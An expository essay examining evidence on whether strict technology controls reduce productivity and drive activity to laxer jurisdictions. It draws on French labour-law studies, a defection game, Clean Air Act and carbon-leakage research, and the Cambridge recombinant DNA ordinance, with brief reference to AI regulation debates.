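# Do strict technology controls reduce productivity and drive activity to rival jurisdictions?

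## The claim and how to test it

A strict technology control is a ban, a moratorium, a licence requirement, a funding limit or an export limit that stops some use of a technology or slows it greatly. Governments have put such controls on polluting machinery, genetic engineering, embryo research, encryption software and Bitcoin mining. Many people now want them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models of their time. A few writers also discuss them for brain emulations, hypothetical computer programs that would each copy a particular brain closely enough to do that person's work. Opponents usually make two claims. Controls cost output and innovation, they say, and controls will not hold anyway, because some rival jurisdiction will stay out and take the business. (A jurisdiction is any territory with its own power to make rules: a city, a state, a country or the EU.)

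Both arguments appear in the current debate over AI rules. *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation* (Levine, 2025), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, points to the hundreds of AI bills that American state and local lawmakers have proposed and sets out the opportunities lost to such rules. *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026), from ITIF, another Washington think tank, also argues that the rules help rivals. It says Western firms move engineers and capital into compliance, while state-backed Chinese competitors carry no comparable burden at home and expand in the markets where American firms face the heaviest rules. People who favour regulation also argue that strict rules can drive work abroad. In *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, published by United Nations University in March 2026, the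 university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, warns that developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome may take their work to a laxer one. He proposes that governments recognise one another's safety certificates.

The productivity claim and the defection claim can each be true without the other, though people often conflate them. A ban on a profitable industry that cannot move may cost a country a lot without driving anything abroad, while a licence requirement for a small trade may send every firm in it over the border at almost no cost to the economy. Firms moving is also different from governments defecting. Regulatory arbitrage is when a firm or person moves or rearranges an activity so that a weaker rule applies to it. Jurisdictional defection is when a government refuses, drops or weakens a control to gain from the restraint of others. A race to the bottom occurs when governments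 weaken their rules in turn, each to keep or attract activity.

### What a control costs

Productivity is output per unit of input. Labour productivity divides output by hours worked, while total factor productivity divides it by all inputs combined, including machines and materials. A firm under a new rule often buys equipment to comply, which lowers its total factor productivity but leaves its labour productivity unchanged. Neither measure counts the harm that the rule prevents. A steelworks that fits filters uses more inputs to make the same steel, so its measured productivity falls by the same amount however many lives the filters save. A fall in measured productivity therefore doesn't by itself show that the control was a mistake.

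The immediate cost, which economists call the static cost, includes staff time, sites that firms may no longer use, and products they have to withdraw. The rest is innovation that never happens, which is much harder to see because firms don't file patents on ideas they drop. One careful attempt to measure it uses French labour law, which has little to do with technology.

In France, a firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative, among other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, estimated that the static cost of these duties is equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. They took each firm's technology as given. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, studied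 how the same duties affect innovation. They reason that a successful new product makes a firm grow, and for a firm of 49 people growth triggers the duties, so the product is worth less to the owner. Firms already past 50 also keep slightly less of the gain from each new product.

They matched patents to the tax records of 182,347 French firms from 1994 to 2007, all with 10 to 100 employees when they entered the data. The share of firms with a patent rises almost linearly with firm size, dips just below 50 employees, and then rises more slowly. Because the dip could have other causes, they added a stricter test using jumps in foreign demand for goods that a firm already exports. These jumps enlarge the firm's market independently of its own actions. Among 20,640 exporting manufacturers, a 10% larger market led to about 1.1% more patents after a two-year lag. The response was far weaker in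 firms with 45 to 49 employees.

To extend the result at the threshold to the whole economy, Aghion and colleagues used a model in which the duties act like a tax on profit at a rate τ. The model predicts that the line relating patents to firm size is flatter above 50 employees, with a slope (1 − τ)^(1/(η − 1)) times the slope below, where η describes how steeply research costs rise as a firm tries to innovate more. The measured ratio of the slopes is 0.949. With η at 1.5, a value from earlier work, τ is about 2.6%. In the model, a tax of that size lowers innovation across the economy by 5.7% and annual growth by about a tenth of a percentage point. They value the loss at 2.2% of consumption or more, on top of static losses that Garicano and colleagues had estimated at between 1.3% and 3.4%. Counting only the static losses would miss roughly half of the total.

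The 5.7% estimate is uncertain, though. It rises to 9.2% if η is 1.3 and falls to 2.9% if η is 2. Statistical noise in the two slopes alone spreads the middle half of the estimates from about 1% to more than 10%. The missing patents are also mostly minor, since the dip barely shows among the most-cited tenth of patents. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that they left out any benefits of the works councils and committees.

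*Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) suggests that many French firms declaring 49 employees had grown past 50 without reporting it. Far more firms declare 49 employees than 50 on their tax returns, which economists had interpreted as firms refusing to grow. But this excess disappeared when Askenazy and colleagues counted staff from payroll records, which are much harder to falsify. The share of firms that declare fewer people than they employ jumps from about 50% to about 70% at the threshold, and the presence of a works council is correlated with the size a firm declares.

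Aghion and colleagues answer that the payroll figures contain errors of their own, and that their estimate for the whole economy rests on firms well away from the line. This supports the 5.7% estimate better than it supports the dip, which may partly reflect what sort of firm misstates its headcount. Even the 5.7% is somewhat uncertain, since under-reporting continues in firms of more than 70 people. The figure also does not apply to a technology ban, because a ban falls with full force on one field, while the French duties fall lightly on every industry. But with a ban, too, lost innovation may be as large as the static cost, and firms may evade the rule even though estimates of its cost assume they obey it.

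### When a government gains by defecting

Whether governments will defect depends on what each gains and loses, and a simple game shows the exact conditions. In the game, two identical countries each have a government that either leaves a technology free or controls it. Free use earns a country 11 and does 6 of harm to each country, including itself. Controlled use earns 4 and harms neither.

If both governments control the technology, each country gets 4. If both leave it free, each gets 11 − 6 − 6 = −1. If only one leaves it free, that country gets 11 − 6 = 5, and its neighbour, which still suffers harm of 6, gets 4 − 6 = −2. Each country therefore does better by leaving the technology free, whatever the other does. It gets 5 rather than 4 if the other controls the technology, and −1 rather than −2 if the other leaves it free. So both governments leave it free and both countries end at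 −1, when they could have had 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and people who say that controls invite defection usually have something like it in mind.

The answer depends on the numbers. The table gives one country's payoff in this game and in three others, each differing from an earlier line by one change.

| | Both control | Both free | Free alone | Controls alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of 6 at home and 6 abroad | 4 | −1 | 5 | −2 |
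| Harm of 9 at home and 3 abroad | 4 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Harm of 6 and 6; a lone free country loses 2 in trade | 4 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Harm of 9 and 3; activity worth 3 moves to a lone free country | 4 | −1 | 5 | −2 |

Suppose first that the total harm stays at 12 but falls mostly at home, with 9 there and 3 abroad. If the other country controls the technology, a country gets 4 from control and 2 from free use. If the other country allows free use, it gets 1 from control and −1 from free use. Control is better whatever the other government does, so no treaty is needed. Before harm is counted, free use earns 7 more than controlled use, and a selfish government weighs that gain only against the harm to its own people. A domestic harm of 9 outweighs the gain, but a harm of 6 does not. The 7 is the output lost to control, so the defection claim depends partly on the productivity claim. If control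 reduced output by only 5, it would hold without a treaty even with a domestic harm of 6.

If harm is again 6 and 6, but a country that allows free use alone loses 2 because the controlling country shuts its market to the product, then free use alone yields 3, less than the 4 from joint control. If the other country also allows free use, free use still yields −1, compared with −2 for control. "Both control" and "both free" are therefore each stable, because neither government gains by changing course alone. Each government's better choice depends on what it expects of the other, and with these payoffs it does better to control if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

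The bottom row of the table shows the opponents' strongest case. Harm again falls mostly at home, which should make control easy, but this time activity with a net worth of 3 moves from a lone controlling country to the free one. The free country gets 2 + 3 = 5 and the controlling one gets 1 − 3 = −2, exactly the payoffs of the original dilemma. The movement of firms can therefore create a temptation to defect where the harm itself would create none. How much activity actually moves has to be measured.

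Control is easier to sustain if the two governments face the original dilemma every year. If each threatens to abandon control for good once the other does, a government that defects gains 1 in the first year and loses 5 in every later year. Both will keep their controls as long as each values next year's payoff at least a sixth as much as this year's. The threat works only if each government can see what the other is doing, which is easier with steel mills than with software. Real countries also differ in size and in how much harm they expect, and models of AI races add a prize for whoever finishes first.

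A race to the bottom requires more than one defection. Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, surveyed research on labour rules, environmental protection, corporate governance, and banking and finance. They argue that a race occurs only if firms migrate in response to differences between rules and governments shape their rules to influence that migration. They found that both conditions rarely held together. Far more often, politics within each jurisdiction produced a patchwork of rules, and where rules did converge, the cause was more often deliberate harmonisation or imitation. This broad survey counts against the general form of the claim, but it covers established industries and offers little evidence about a technology that governments regard as a matter of national power.

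### How controls leak, and what holds activity in place

Activity can escape a control in four ways, each of which leaves different evidence in the data. First, a laboratory or plant can close at home and open abroad, where output then rises. Second, imports can replace home production while home use continues, which shows up in the import figures. Third, users can get around the rule without moving, as the French firms did with their headcounts, and the only evidence may be a mismatch between two sets of records. Fourth, the government can weaken the control through exemptions, delay or repeal. Economists call it displacement when activity ends up elsewhere instead of ending, and they have looked for it longest among polluting factories.

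How easily activity can move to another jurisdiction depends a good deal on the product. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, point out that a firm that moves a car plant abroad still has to bring the cars back through a port, where officials can find and seize them. Small and very profitable goods such as drugs are harder to stop. Digital services are harder still, because a firm can supply them from anywhere at almost no extra cost. For example, Google scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where copyright law has a fair use defence, and Europeans could then use the service without Google having copied anything in Europe. An open-weight model, an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, is probably close to the hardest case, because once the file is public it can spread without any physical shipment for officials to inspect.

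However, control over access to customers gives governments strong leverage over firms. A market-access rule applies to whatever firms sell in a territory, wherever they made it, so they can't avoid the rule by moving production. Firms that want to sell in the EU often follow EU rules worldwide, so the EU sets a global standard without needing other governments to agree. Bradford (2012) named this pattern in *The Brussels Effect*. For example, after the EU required USB-C ports on phones sold there, Apple put them on iPhones worldwide, although it could have kept its own connector in other markets.

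Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gives five conditions for the effect. The jurisdiction needs a large consumer market, officials with the capacity to regulate it, and the political will to write strict rules. The rules must apply to something that cannot move elsewhere, such as a consumer market, rather than to something mobile like capital. Firms must also find it cheaper or wiser to sell one version of a product worldwide than to make a laxer one for other markets. Bradford argues that where all five hold, competition between rules raises standards. Foreign governments may then copy the EU's law, sometimes because their own exporters already comply and want local competitors to do the same.

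The fourth condition is the hardest for strict controls to meet. A rule about what people may buy binds any seller in the world, but a ban on a line of research or a kind of production doesn't bind a firm that can do the work and sell the result elsewhere. The Brussels effect also counters only the defection claim, not the productivity claim. The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* points out that consumers around the world pay for Europe's standards. The think tank also warns that the effect may weaken in technology because EU lawmakers have grown too sure of it.

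Skill and capital also keep activity in place, because both concentrate in particular locations. When Lancieri and colleagues wrote, TSMC of Taiwan made most of the chips for training large AI models, and they judged that other countries could not overcome the shortage of expertise just by spending more. A laboratory that leaves such a cluster leaves behind its suppliers and future recruits. But if a control lasts long enough for a cluster to form abroad, lifting it will not bring people back, because the new cluster will keep them there.

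Countries can also enforce their rules abroad. American and European competition authorities once acted only against cartels on their own soil. As cartels became international, the authorities began to prosecute any agreement that raised prices at home, wherever the firms had made it. In 2018, after a court ruled that Microsoft need not give the FBI emails from its European data centres, the US Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which obliges American companies to hand over data under a warrant even when the server is in another country. Enforcement abroad works best when the country is large and the firm has something to lose there.

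### How firms and governments play rules against each other

Lancieri and colleagues put these moves in order, starting with one government and no foreign politics. The government decides whether to regulate a technology, normally with a rule that applies only within its borders, because such a rule is cheaper to enforce. Firms then comply, withdraw from the market, or "evade", which means moving the activity to a laxer country while still hoping to serve customers in the strict one. If firms evade, the government either tolerates it or extends its law to cover conduct abroad. Lancieri and colleagues judge that evasion is fairly rare even among digital businesses, partly because firms can anticipate that extension.

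Once other governments are added to the game, a firm can share the profits of its relocation with the country that receives it, through salaries, exports and tax, which gives that country's government a reason to keep its rules light. Ireland is the example given. As more technology companies settled there, its government had more reason to cater to them, while other EU countries bore part of the cost. Luxembourg and the Netherlands began to match its terms. The table values this relocated activity at 3, and the shared profits explain why governments compete for it. Strict governments can respond by extending their laws abroad, but if several do so at once, their requirements conflict. Firms must then make different versions for different places and lose economies of scale.

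Lancieri and colleagues describe four possible global outcomes, which depend on how far governments disagree and how much scale matters to the product. If adapting a product is cheap, many local regimes can coexist, as they do in consumer protection, and governments tolerate some arbitrage to avoid conflict. If divergence is expensive and the disagreement is small enough to bridge, governments harmonise their rules, as competition authorities did for mergers through the OECD and their own network. If governments cannot agree but scale matters a great deal, firms may harmonise by adopting the strictest large market's rule everywhere. This is the Brussels effect, and it lasts only while no other government insists on a different standard. If governments care more about their own rules than about scale, the market fragments, as when Google and Meta left China over its requirements.

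In two of these outcomes, harmonisation and the Brussels effect, a strict control also applies outside the country that wrote it. Under side-by-side regimes, it remains in force at home, with some leakage. Fragmentation can also protect it, because a closed market keeps out products made under laxer rules, though its citizens may pay more for worse products.

Lancieri and colleagues expect AI rules to fragment, with occasional bursts of cooperation inside blocs of friendly countries. They think too much is at stake for any government to let another write its rules. They also see a danger that companies will play governments off against one another until the rules are weak everywhere. In a shorter account of the same work, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold read President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which withdrew several of the previous administration's AI safety measures, as a step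 in that direction. In their view, it encourages firms to move to the United States and puts any government that stays strict at a greater disadvantage. They think broad safeguards like those on nuclear weapons would become possible if governments agreed that AI models threaten mankind.

The framework is useful for identifying moves that a simple prisoner's dilemma leaves out, especially extraterritorial law. But it is a classification illustrated with examples its creators chose, so it can't be used to estimate how often firms evade controls or how often governments give in.

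### What good evidence looks like

A simple before-and-after comparison is almost worthless here, because industries rise and fall for many reasons besides regulation. An estimate needs a comparison group of similar firms, regions or countries that the control did not affect. Occasionally a sudden ban hits one group and spares a similar one, creating a natural experiment. Researchers usually analyse these with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the affected group with the change in the unaffected group over the same period. Without a sudden event, governments may have placed controls where the industry was already weak, or where they expected the cost to be low. The French study partly avoids this problem by comparing firms within one country.

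Displacement makes the comparison overstate the loss from a ban. Suppose country A bans an activity and its output falls from 100 to 60, while output in country B, which has no ban, rises from 100 to 130. The difference-in-differences estimate of A's loss is 70, because A fell by 40 and B rose by 30. But suppose 20 of B's output comes from firms that left A. Without them B would have reached 110, and so, presumably, would A without the ban. A's true loss is then 50, of which 20 moved to B and 30 ended. The estimate of 70 counts the 20 that moved twice, once as A's loss and once as B's growth. To avoid this, a researcher needs a third country too remote to receive the firms that leave, or records that track particular firms, machines or people across the border.

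The split between the 20 that moved and the 30 that stopped matters as much as the total. A's economy loses all 50. For someone who wanted the ban to reduce a worldwide harm, it failed with the 20, since the harm continues elsewhere. It worked with the 30, but whether that was worth having depends on how much good the activity did alongside the harm. Measuring lost innovation also takes a longer record, since a project that nobody started in the first year might not have yielded a product until the tenth.

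Evidence of defection has to come from what other governments did after the control began and the reasons they gave, such as whether they loosened a rule, turned down a proposal to join, or courted the firms that were leaving. Output figures can show that firms moved, but not that any government intended them to. A country whose law was already permissive, and whose government keeps it that way for its own reasons, may gain a great deal from a neighbour's ban without having defected.

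## Clean air rules and the movement of factories

Economists have tested both claims longest on air pollution, and much of the best evidence comes from American factories in the 1970s and 1980s. Before 1970 the United States left air pollution mostly to its states. Greenstone (2002), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, writes that few states found it in their interest to be strict with their own factories. They may have feared losing plants to their neighbours if they acted alone. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970 set national limits for carbon monoxide, ozone, sulphur dioxide and airborne particles. From 1977 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could also penalise states that did not enforce them.

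The limits are the same everywhere, but factories face stricter rules in counties that miss them. Each year the EPA classifies every county as meeting or missing the limit for each pollutant. In a county that misses it (a "nonattainment" county), a plant that emits the pollutant must install the cleanest equipment achievable when it opens or expands, whatever the cost, and must offset its new emissions with a larger cut elsewhere in the county. Existing plants there face emission limits and more inspections. In a county that meets the limit, officials consider the cost to the plant, and they leave most existing plants alone. Factories that don't emit the pollutant are exempt from these rules in both kinds of county.

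Researchers can follow one plant as its county moves between strict and lenient status, compare it with similar plants in lenient counties, and use nearby clean factories to account for local conditions. For example, the recession of 1980–82 hurt both clean and dirty plants in Pittsburgh, so only the extra decline among dirty plants could reflect the rules. Wind also helps researchers separate the effect of the rules from that of local industry. Some counties in the Northeast missed the ozone limit partly because wind carried ozone from the Ohio Valley, so their strict status did not depend only on their own factories. But lenient counties also had some rules, so these comparisons measure the cost of extra strictness, not of the whole Act.

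### The cost to regulated plants

Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012), in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, calculated each plant's total factor productivity from nearly 1.2 million yearly factory records covering 1972 to 1993. Heavy emitters under strict status produced 2.6% less from the same inputs. The loss was 1.6% when they left out plants that had changed industry, and 4.4% when they controlled in finer detail for yearly changes in each industry and region. The effect varied widely by industry, with makers of organic chemicals losing about 17% and pulp and paper mills gaining 2.5%. A single year of strict status still affected productivity two years later.

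Greenstone and colleagues think the true productivity loss is larger than 2.6%, partly because their data record plants' revenue, not their output. If a plant makes 4% less and raises its prices by 1.4%, its revenue falls by only about 2.6%. Across 459 industries, they found that prices rose by about 0.35% for each 1% fall in productivity. Revenue therefore reflects only about 65% of the true loss, so a measured loss of 2.6% implies a true loss of 4.0% (2.6 divided by 0.65). This pattern can be checked for ready-mixed concrete, because the census counts its output in cubic yards. Under strict status, concrete plants' revenue per unit of input fell only 0.6%, but their prices rose 2.7% and their physical productivity fell 3.3%, although the last figure is statistically weak.

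The 2.6% estimate also leaves out plants that closed, which probably suffered most. Heavy emitters were about a tenth more likely to close in a given year under strict status. To estimate the missing losses, Greenstone and colleagues assumed that every plant that closed would have done worse than the median. If 6% of plants close, the median for all plants is then at about the 44th percentile of the survivors, and the correction is the gap between that and the survivors' own median. This correction alone raises the estimated loss from 2.6% to 3.3%. Both corrections together raise it to 4.8%, or about $21 billion a year in 2010 dollars, equal to 8.8% of manufacturing profits.

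The correction for closures may be too large. It uses all closures among the regulated plants, but plants in lenient counties close too, and only the difference between the two groups should count. The 2.6% estimate is therefore more reliable than the 4.8% one. Under either estimate, the rules imposed a real cost on a limited group of plants.

That result is some evidence against the Porter hypothesis, the idea, named after the business scholar Michael Porter, that strict environmental rules can make firms more competitive. The weak version is that well-designed rules spur innovation, and the strong version is that this innovation often more than repays the cost of complying. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) reviews two decades of research on both versions.

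The weak version has good support. Calel and Dechezleprêtre, for instance, found that the EU's carbon market raised low-carbon innovation among regulated firms by 30% relative to a comparison group. Unlike the French labour duties, a price on pollution makes one kind of invention more valuable. But the new innovation sometimes displaces other innovation. When fuel prices rose, carmakers innovated more in electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars, almost entirely at the expense of innovation in combustion engines. Calel and Dechezleprêtre found no such displacement in the firms they studied.

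The strong version has much less support. Studies that trace the effects of regulation through innovation to profit find that the gains from innovation do not outweigh the cost of the rules. There are exceptions. Refineries around Los Angeles, which faced some of the strictest air rules in the country, lost productivity at first but overtook refineries elsewhere within a few years. A study of 60,000 companies in 23 rich countries found that stricter policy briefly raised productivity at the most productive firms and lowered it at weaker ones. Dechezleprêtre and Sato conclude that innovation offsets part of the direct cost of regulation, but they found no evidence that it makes regulated firms more competitive overall.

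None of these productivity figures includes the value of cleaner air, which was the purpose of the rules. Pollution fell more in strict counties than in lenient ones during the 1970s and 1980s. Greenstone and colleagues list fewer deaths and illnesses, more attractive cities and lower spending on medicines among the benefits, but they don't estimate the total value. They also note that the costs to other industries, especially electricity, are largely unknown. As a rough calculation, if preventing one early death is worth $7 million, a value in the range American agencies have used, then avoiding about 3,000 deaths a year would cover the $21 billion. That is between one and two deaths per 100,000 Americans at the time, and counting avoided illnesses would lower the number needed.

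### Jobs and new factories

Greenstone used 1.75 million plant records from the Census of Manufactures to study where production went. He estimated that between 1972 and 1987, polluting industries in strict counties lost about 590,000 jobs (3.4% of manufacturing employment) relative to those in lenient counties, along with $37 billion of capital and $75 billion of output in 1987 dollars. These estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for jobs runs from about 118,000 to more than a million, and the intervals for capital and output include zero.

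The 590,000 figure also doesn't measure the national loss, because a job that moves from a strict county to a lenient one counts twice. If all the lost jobs had moved this way, strict counties would have lost about 295,000 jobs and the country as a whole would have lost none. Greenstone doubts that so many jobs moved within the country, because lenient counties can become strict later and because steelworks and paper mills are expensive to move. But he cannot tell from his data how many jobs went abroad.

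New plants seem to respond more strongly than old ones, at least over short distances. In New York State in the 1980s, strict status cut a county's inflow of relocating plants by nearly 63%, according to one of the studies that Dechezleprêtre and Sato review. But Levinson (1996) found that differences between whole states had no systematic effect on where companies put new plants. Both results can hold because neighbouring counties offer much the same workers, roads and customers, so pollution rules can determine which one a company chooses, while distant states differ in many other ways. The same reasoning suggests that a similar difference in rules between countries would move fewer factories than one between counties.

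Workers may lose substantial earnings even when their jobs reappear elsewhere. Walker (2013) followed people whose plants came under stricter rules after the Clean Air Act's 1990 amendments. The average worker lost the equivalent of 20% of their earnings before the change, nearly all of it because of unemployment. In total, workers at newly regulated plants lost more than $5.4 billion. A control may therefore cost an economy little but seriously harm a small group, which has good reason to oppose it.

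### Whether dirty industries move abroad

The pollution haven hypothesis predicts that dirty production will concentrate in countries with lax rules. A more modest claim, the pollution haven effect, is that stricter rules push some production abroad, even if other costs still determine where most of it takes place. Early studies found little sign of either. Some even found that industries with high pollution costs were leading exporters.

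*Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) gave reasons why those studies could have missed a real effect. Many compared different industries at a single point in time, and industries differ in much more than their pollution costs. Mexico has an advantage in labour-intensive industries, which are often fairly clean, while Canada has one in natural resource industries, which are often dirty. American imports from Mexico, where rules were lax, therefore looked clean and those from stricter Canada looked dirty, the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts. The studies also had no good measure of foreign rules. If foreign rules tighten along with American ones, American firms' costs rise but imports may not.

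The last problem is that imports change the measured cost of pollution control. Suppose one half of an industry spends 2% of its value added on pollution control and the other half spends 10%, for an average of 6%. New rules would raise these figures to 3% and 15%, but the dirtier half moves abroad instead. The average for the remaining half is 3%. A researcher sees pollution costs halve while imports rise, and concludes that strict rules don't drive production away, even though they drove away half the industry.

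Levinson and Taylor tracked changes within about 130 American industries from 1977 to 1986, which removes any fixed advantage that Mexico or Canada had. To deal with the other two problems, they predicted each industry's reported costs from conditions in the states where it was already concentrated in 1977, such as local incomes and pollution from other industries. Those conditions influence how strict a state is, but a single small industry should have little influence on them.

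On this measure, a 1% rise in pollution costs increased net imports by 0.4% from Mexico and 0.6% from Canada. For the average industry, the extra net imports equalled about 10% of the growth in trade with the two countries over the period. Levinson and Taylor (2004), in the working-paper version of *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, put the share at more than half for the 20 industries that regulation hit hardest. The exact sizes are doubtful because the variables they used to predict costs failed a standard validity test. But they still found a smaller effect when they simply compared changes in reported costs with changes in imports.

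Imports can rise without any firm relocating, so they are only indirect evidence of movement. Hanna (2010) studied firms directly and found that American multinationals based in strict counties raised their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. Other research on British firms and on American investment in four developing countries found little or no such response, and Dechezleprêtre and Sato consider the evidence on foreign investment unresolved. On trade, they accept that a pollution haven effect exists but find it small and concentrated in a few industries. Transport costs, skilled workers, raw materials and nearness to customers matter much more. American imports shifted towards cleaner goods between 1972 and 2001, while American rules were becoming stricter.

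The small average effect may be due as much to the industries as to the rules. Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005) found the effect hard to detect in industries that need a lot of capital, and pointed out that an average over all industries understates the effect on those that can move easily. Most heavy polluters can't move easily, which limits how far the reassuring results on steel and cement apply to a technology that needs only people and computers.

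There is less evidence on whether governments kept their rules weak to attract factories. Kellenberg (2009) found that American multinationals expanded more in countries that enforced their environmental rules poorly, and that poor enforcement mattered more than lax written standards. A government may enforce its rules poorly because it wants foreign plants, which would be defection, or because it has too few inspectors.

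### Carbon prices and border charges

If a steelworks leaves Pittsburgh for Mexico, the air in Pittsburgh improves, but a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted. Economists call the shift of these emissions abroad carbon leakage. If a carbon price cuts emissions by 100 tonnes at home but causes firms to emit 20 tonnes more abroad, the leakage rate is 20%.

The largest test is the EU's carbon market, which began in 2005 and covers about 40% of Europe's greenhouse gas emissions. Firms need an allowance for each tonne they emit. The EU weakened this control from the start by giving free allowances to the industries it thought most likely to leave, which may be why the early results showed little damage. In *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, Colmer, Martin and colleagues compared French manufacturers in the scheme with similar firms outside it, using data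 from 1996 to 2012. The regulated firms cut emissions by 14% in the first phase and 16% in the second, with no detectable fall in jobs or output. Another study, covering 2004 to 2012, found little evidence that carbon prices increased Europe's net imports of cement and steel.

More recent work has found stronger evidence of relocation. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, a systematic review, reports that studies of actual outcomes found firms relocating investment under both the EU scheme and China's pilot schemes. The findings on trade in goods and on shifts within companies were mixed. London Business School describes a working paper in which Känzig, Marenz and Olbert matched thousands of multinationals' African subsidiaries with local emissions data and found leakage from the EU into Africa as new European climate policies took effect. The risk also varies between firms. *Environmental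 policy and investment location* (D'Arcangelo and Galeotti, 2025) models how a country's carbon price affects the chance that a firm will build there, and notes that firms with energy-intensive technology or no easy way to change fuels emit more. A rising price should therefore affect their choices most.

In the model from *Unilateral environmental policy and offshoring* (Bolz, Naumann and Richter, 2025), global emissions fall when carbon taxes differ slightly between countries. But when the taxes differ a lot, leakage can exceed 100%, which means the stricter country's tax raises emissions worldwide. This result is theoretical, but it explains why leakage that was modest at the low carbon prices of the past may not stay modest at high ones.

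The EU has responded with a charge on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which has been in force since January 2026 and is gradually replacing free allowances. *The Network Effects of the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025) explains that under the mechanism, foreign producers of carbon-intensive goods face a carbon price comparable to the one European producers pay. This market-access rule works like the trade penalty in the game, because a country that stays out of carbon pricing no longer gains an advantage in the European market. In Bolz and colleagues' model, such a charge can prevent leakage but also increases income losses and inequality between countries.

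The EU's carbon border charge applies to imports but not exports. A steelmaker that leaves Europe saves nothing on the steel it sells back to Europe, but it avoids the carbon price on steel it sells elsewhere. *Carbon tariffs, emissions leakage, and production relocation* notes that refunding the carbon price to exporters could close this gap. The EU does not yet do so, although the European Commission announced plans in July 2025 to reduce the risk of leakage for exports.

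## Genetic engineering in Massachusetts and West Germany

Genetic engineering in the 1970s needed little more than trained people and a laboratory, so it was much easier to move than a steelworks. In recombinant DNA work, a scientist joins DNA from different sources and puts it into a living cell, often a bacterium. The cell copies the new DNA each time it divides and can make the protein that the DNA encodes, such as human insulin. Cambridge, Massachusetts, and West Germany both restricted this work. Biotechnology companies then moved into Cambridge, while German companies put money into American laboratories.

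*Trust in Science* explains that some of the technique's first users worried about creating bacteria that might carry toxins, resistance to antibiotics or sequences from cancer-causing viruses. In 1974 leading molecular biologists called for a voluntary pause on some experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how the work could continue. They agreed that scientists should build containment into every experiment and match it to the estimated risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned this into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines ranked laboratories from P1, the least secure, to P4, and called for weakened strains of bacteria in riskier experiments. They applied only to researchers with NIH money, and Congress never extended them to private companies.

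### A pause and an ordinance in Cambridge

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, a crowded city also home to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had fought the university for years over parking and new buildings. He learned of the plan from a newspaper in June 1976 and called hearings. In July the city council paused recombinant DNA work, for three months according to Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025) and for six according to *A Controversy On Tape*. A board of nine citizens then heard 75 hours of testimony, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, and found unanimously that the research could proceed under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. The board reported that the possible loss of researchers or grants was never an issue in its deliberations.

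The Cambridge City Council passed its *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) by nine votes to none on 7 February. It made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including companies, and banned any experiment that needed more than P3 containment. Laboratories had to write safety manuals, train their staff, test their organisms for antibiotic resistance and try to monitor their workers' gut bacteria. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure. Later NIH amendments would apply automatically, but if the NIH lowered an experiment's containment level, a city committee had to approve the experiment.

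The ordinance hampered scientists' work. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained to his provost that it forbade work the NIH allowed. Harvard biologists borrowed space at MIT, in New York or further away until their new laboratory was ready. The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert, who feared delays in Cambridge, did important cloning experiments at Porton Down, a British biological warfare laboratory. Scheffler doesn't estimate how much time was lost, but the ordinance clearly displaced research.

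### Whether the ordinance attracted companies

Feldman and Lowe (2008) argue in *Consensus from Controversy* that the strict ordinance unexpectedly created a friendly environment for business and anchored the industry in Cambridge. A simpler explanation is that the companies' founders worked at Harvard and MIT. David Clem, who developed laboratory buildings near MIT, favoured this explanation, attributing his success to "MIT, MIT, MIT, MIT, location, location, location" in Abair's *A New Industry Emerges In Cambridge's Industrial Wasteland*.

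Company papers that Scheffler studied give some support to both. Biogen, which Gilbert and other scientists had founded in 1978, looked for an American laboratory in 1980. One investor warned about Cambridge's rules and suggested neighbouring cities. Biogen's American advisers replied that the laboratory had to be near MIT or Harvard. The company found no suitable site in neighbouring Somerville, and officials in nearby Malden raised concerns about the work. A Biogen vice-president concluded that Cambridge was preferable because the political battle there was over, while the surrounding communities were still uncertain.

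The rule that Biogen wanted was not in force. A 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed it, and the city committee had lost too many members to function. Biogen helped negotiate a replacement, which the council passed in April 1981 by eight votes to one. The replacement targeted private manufacturers and made them help pay for enforcement, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. The city settled for an annual inspection instead of the full annual permit review that Biogen feared most, which could have closed a plant after the company had spent millions on it.

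The experience of a second company, the Genetics Institute, is close to a controlled comparison because it tried three cities in turn. Its founders wanted to be within about 15 minutes of Harvard by public transport. They first chose a building in Somerville, which had no rules on recombinant DNA. In early 1981, some 200 residents came to discuss the plan. The city refused a permit and considered a ban, and the company gave up on the site. It then tried Boston, which also had no rules, and neighbours of the proposed site organised against it. Boston passed an ordinance much like Cambridge's and the laboratory opened, but there was no room for manufacturing. The company moved to Cambridge in 1982.

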